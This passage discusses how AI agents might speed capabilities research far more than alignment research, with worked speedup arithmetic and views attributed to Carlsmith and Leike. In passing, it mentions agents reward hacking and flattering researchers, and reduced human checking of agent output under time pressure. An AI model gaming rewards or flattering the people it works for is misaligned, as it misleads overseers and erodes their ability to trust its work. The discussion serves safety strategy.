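Automation could speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research. Suppose agents make scorable work 20 times faster and leave the speed of other work unchanged. If 90% of the work in capabilities research is scorable, the field becomes about 6.9 times faster (1 / (0.1 + 0.9/20)). If only half the work in alignment research is scorable, that field becomes about 1.9 times faster (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/20)). Wen and colleagues hope that automation will free people to work on vaguer problems, but these speedups already depend on people spending all the time they save on such problems.

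The percentages are invented, and the real difference could be smaller. Carlsmith points out that capabilities research also involves choosing experiments and interpreting results, and that reward hacking and flattery can mislead capabilities researchers too. If these problems slow their work, developers will have a strong incentive to solve them, and the solutions might also help alignment researchers.

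Carlsmith still regards a large difference in speed as one of the most dangerous possibilities. If agents rapidly improved the next generation of models while alignment depended on a few people, those people would run out of time unless developers held back. Leike similarly writes in *Alignment is not solved* that faster capabilities progress might leave little time to work out how to align much more capable systems. Time pressure would also make undetected errors more likely, because the quickest way for alignment researchers to keep up would be to check less of what their agents produced.
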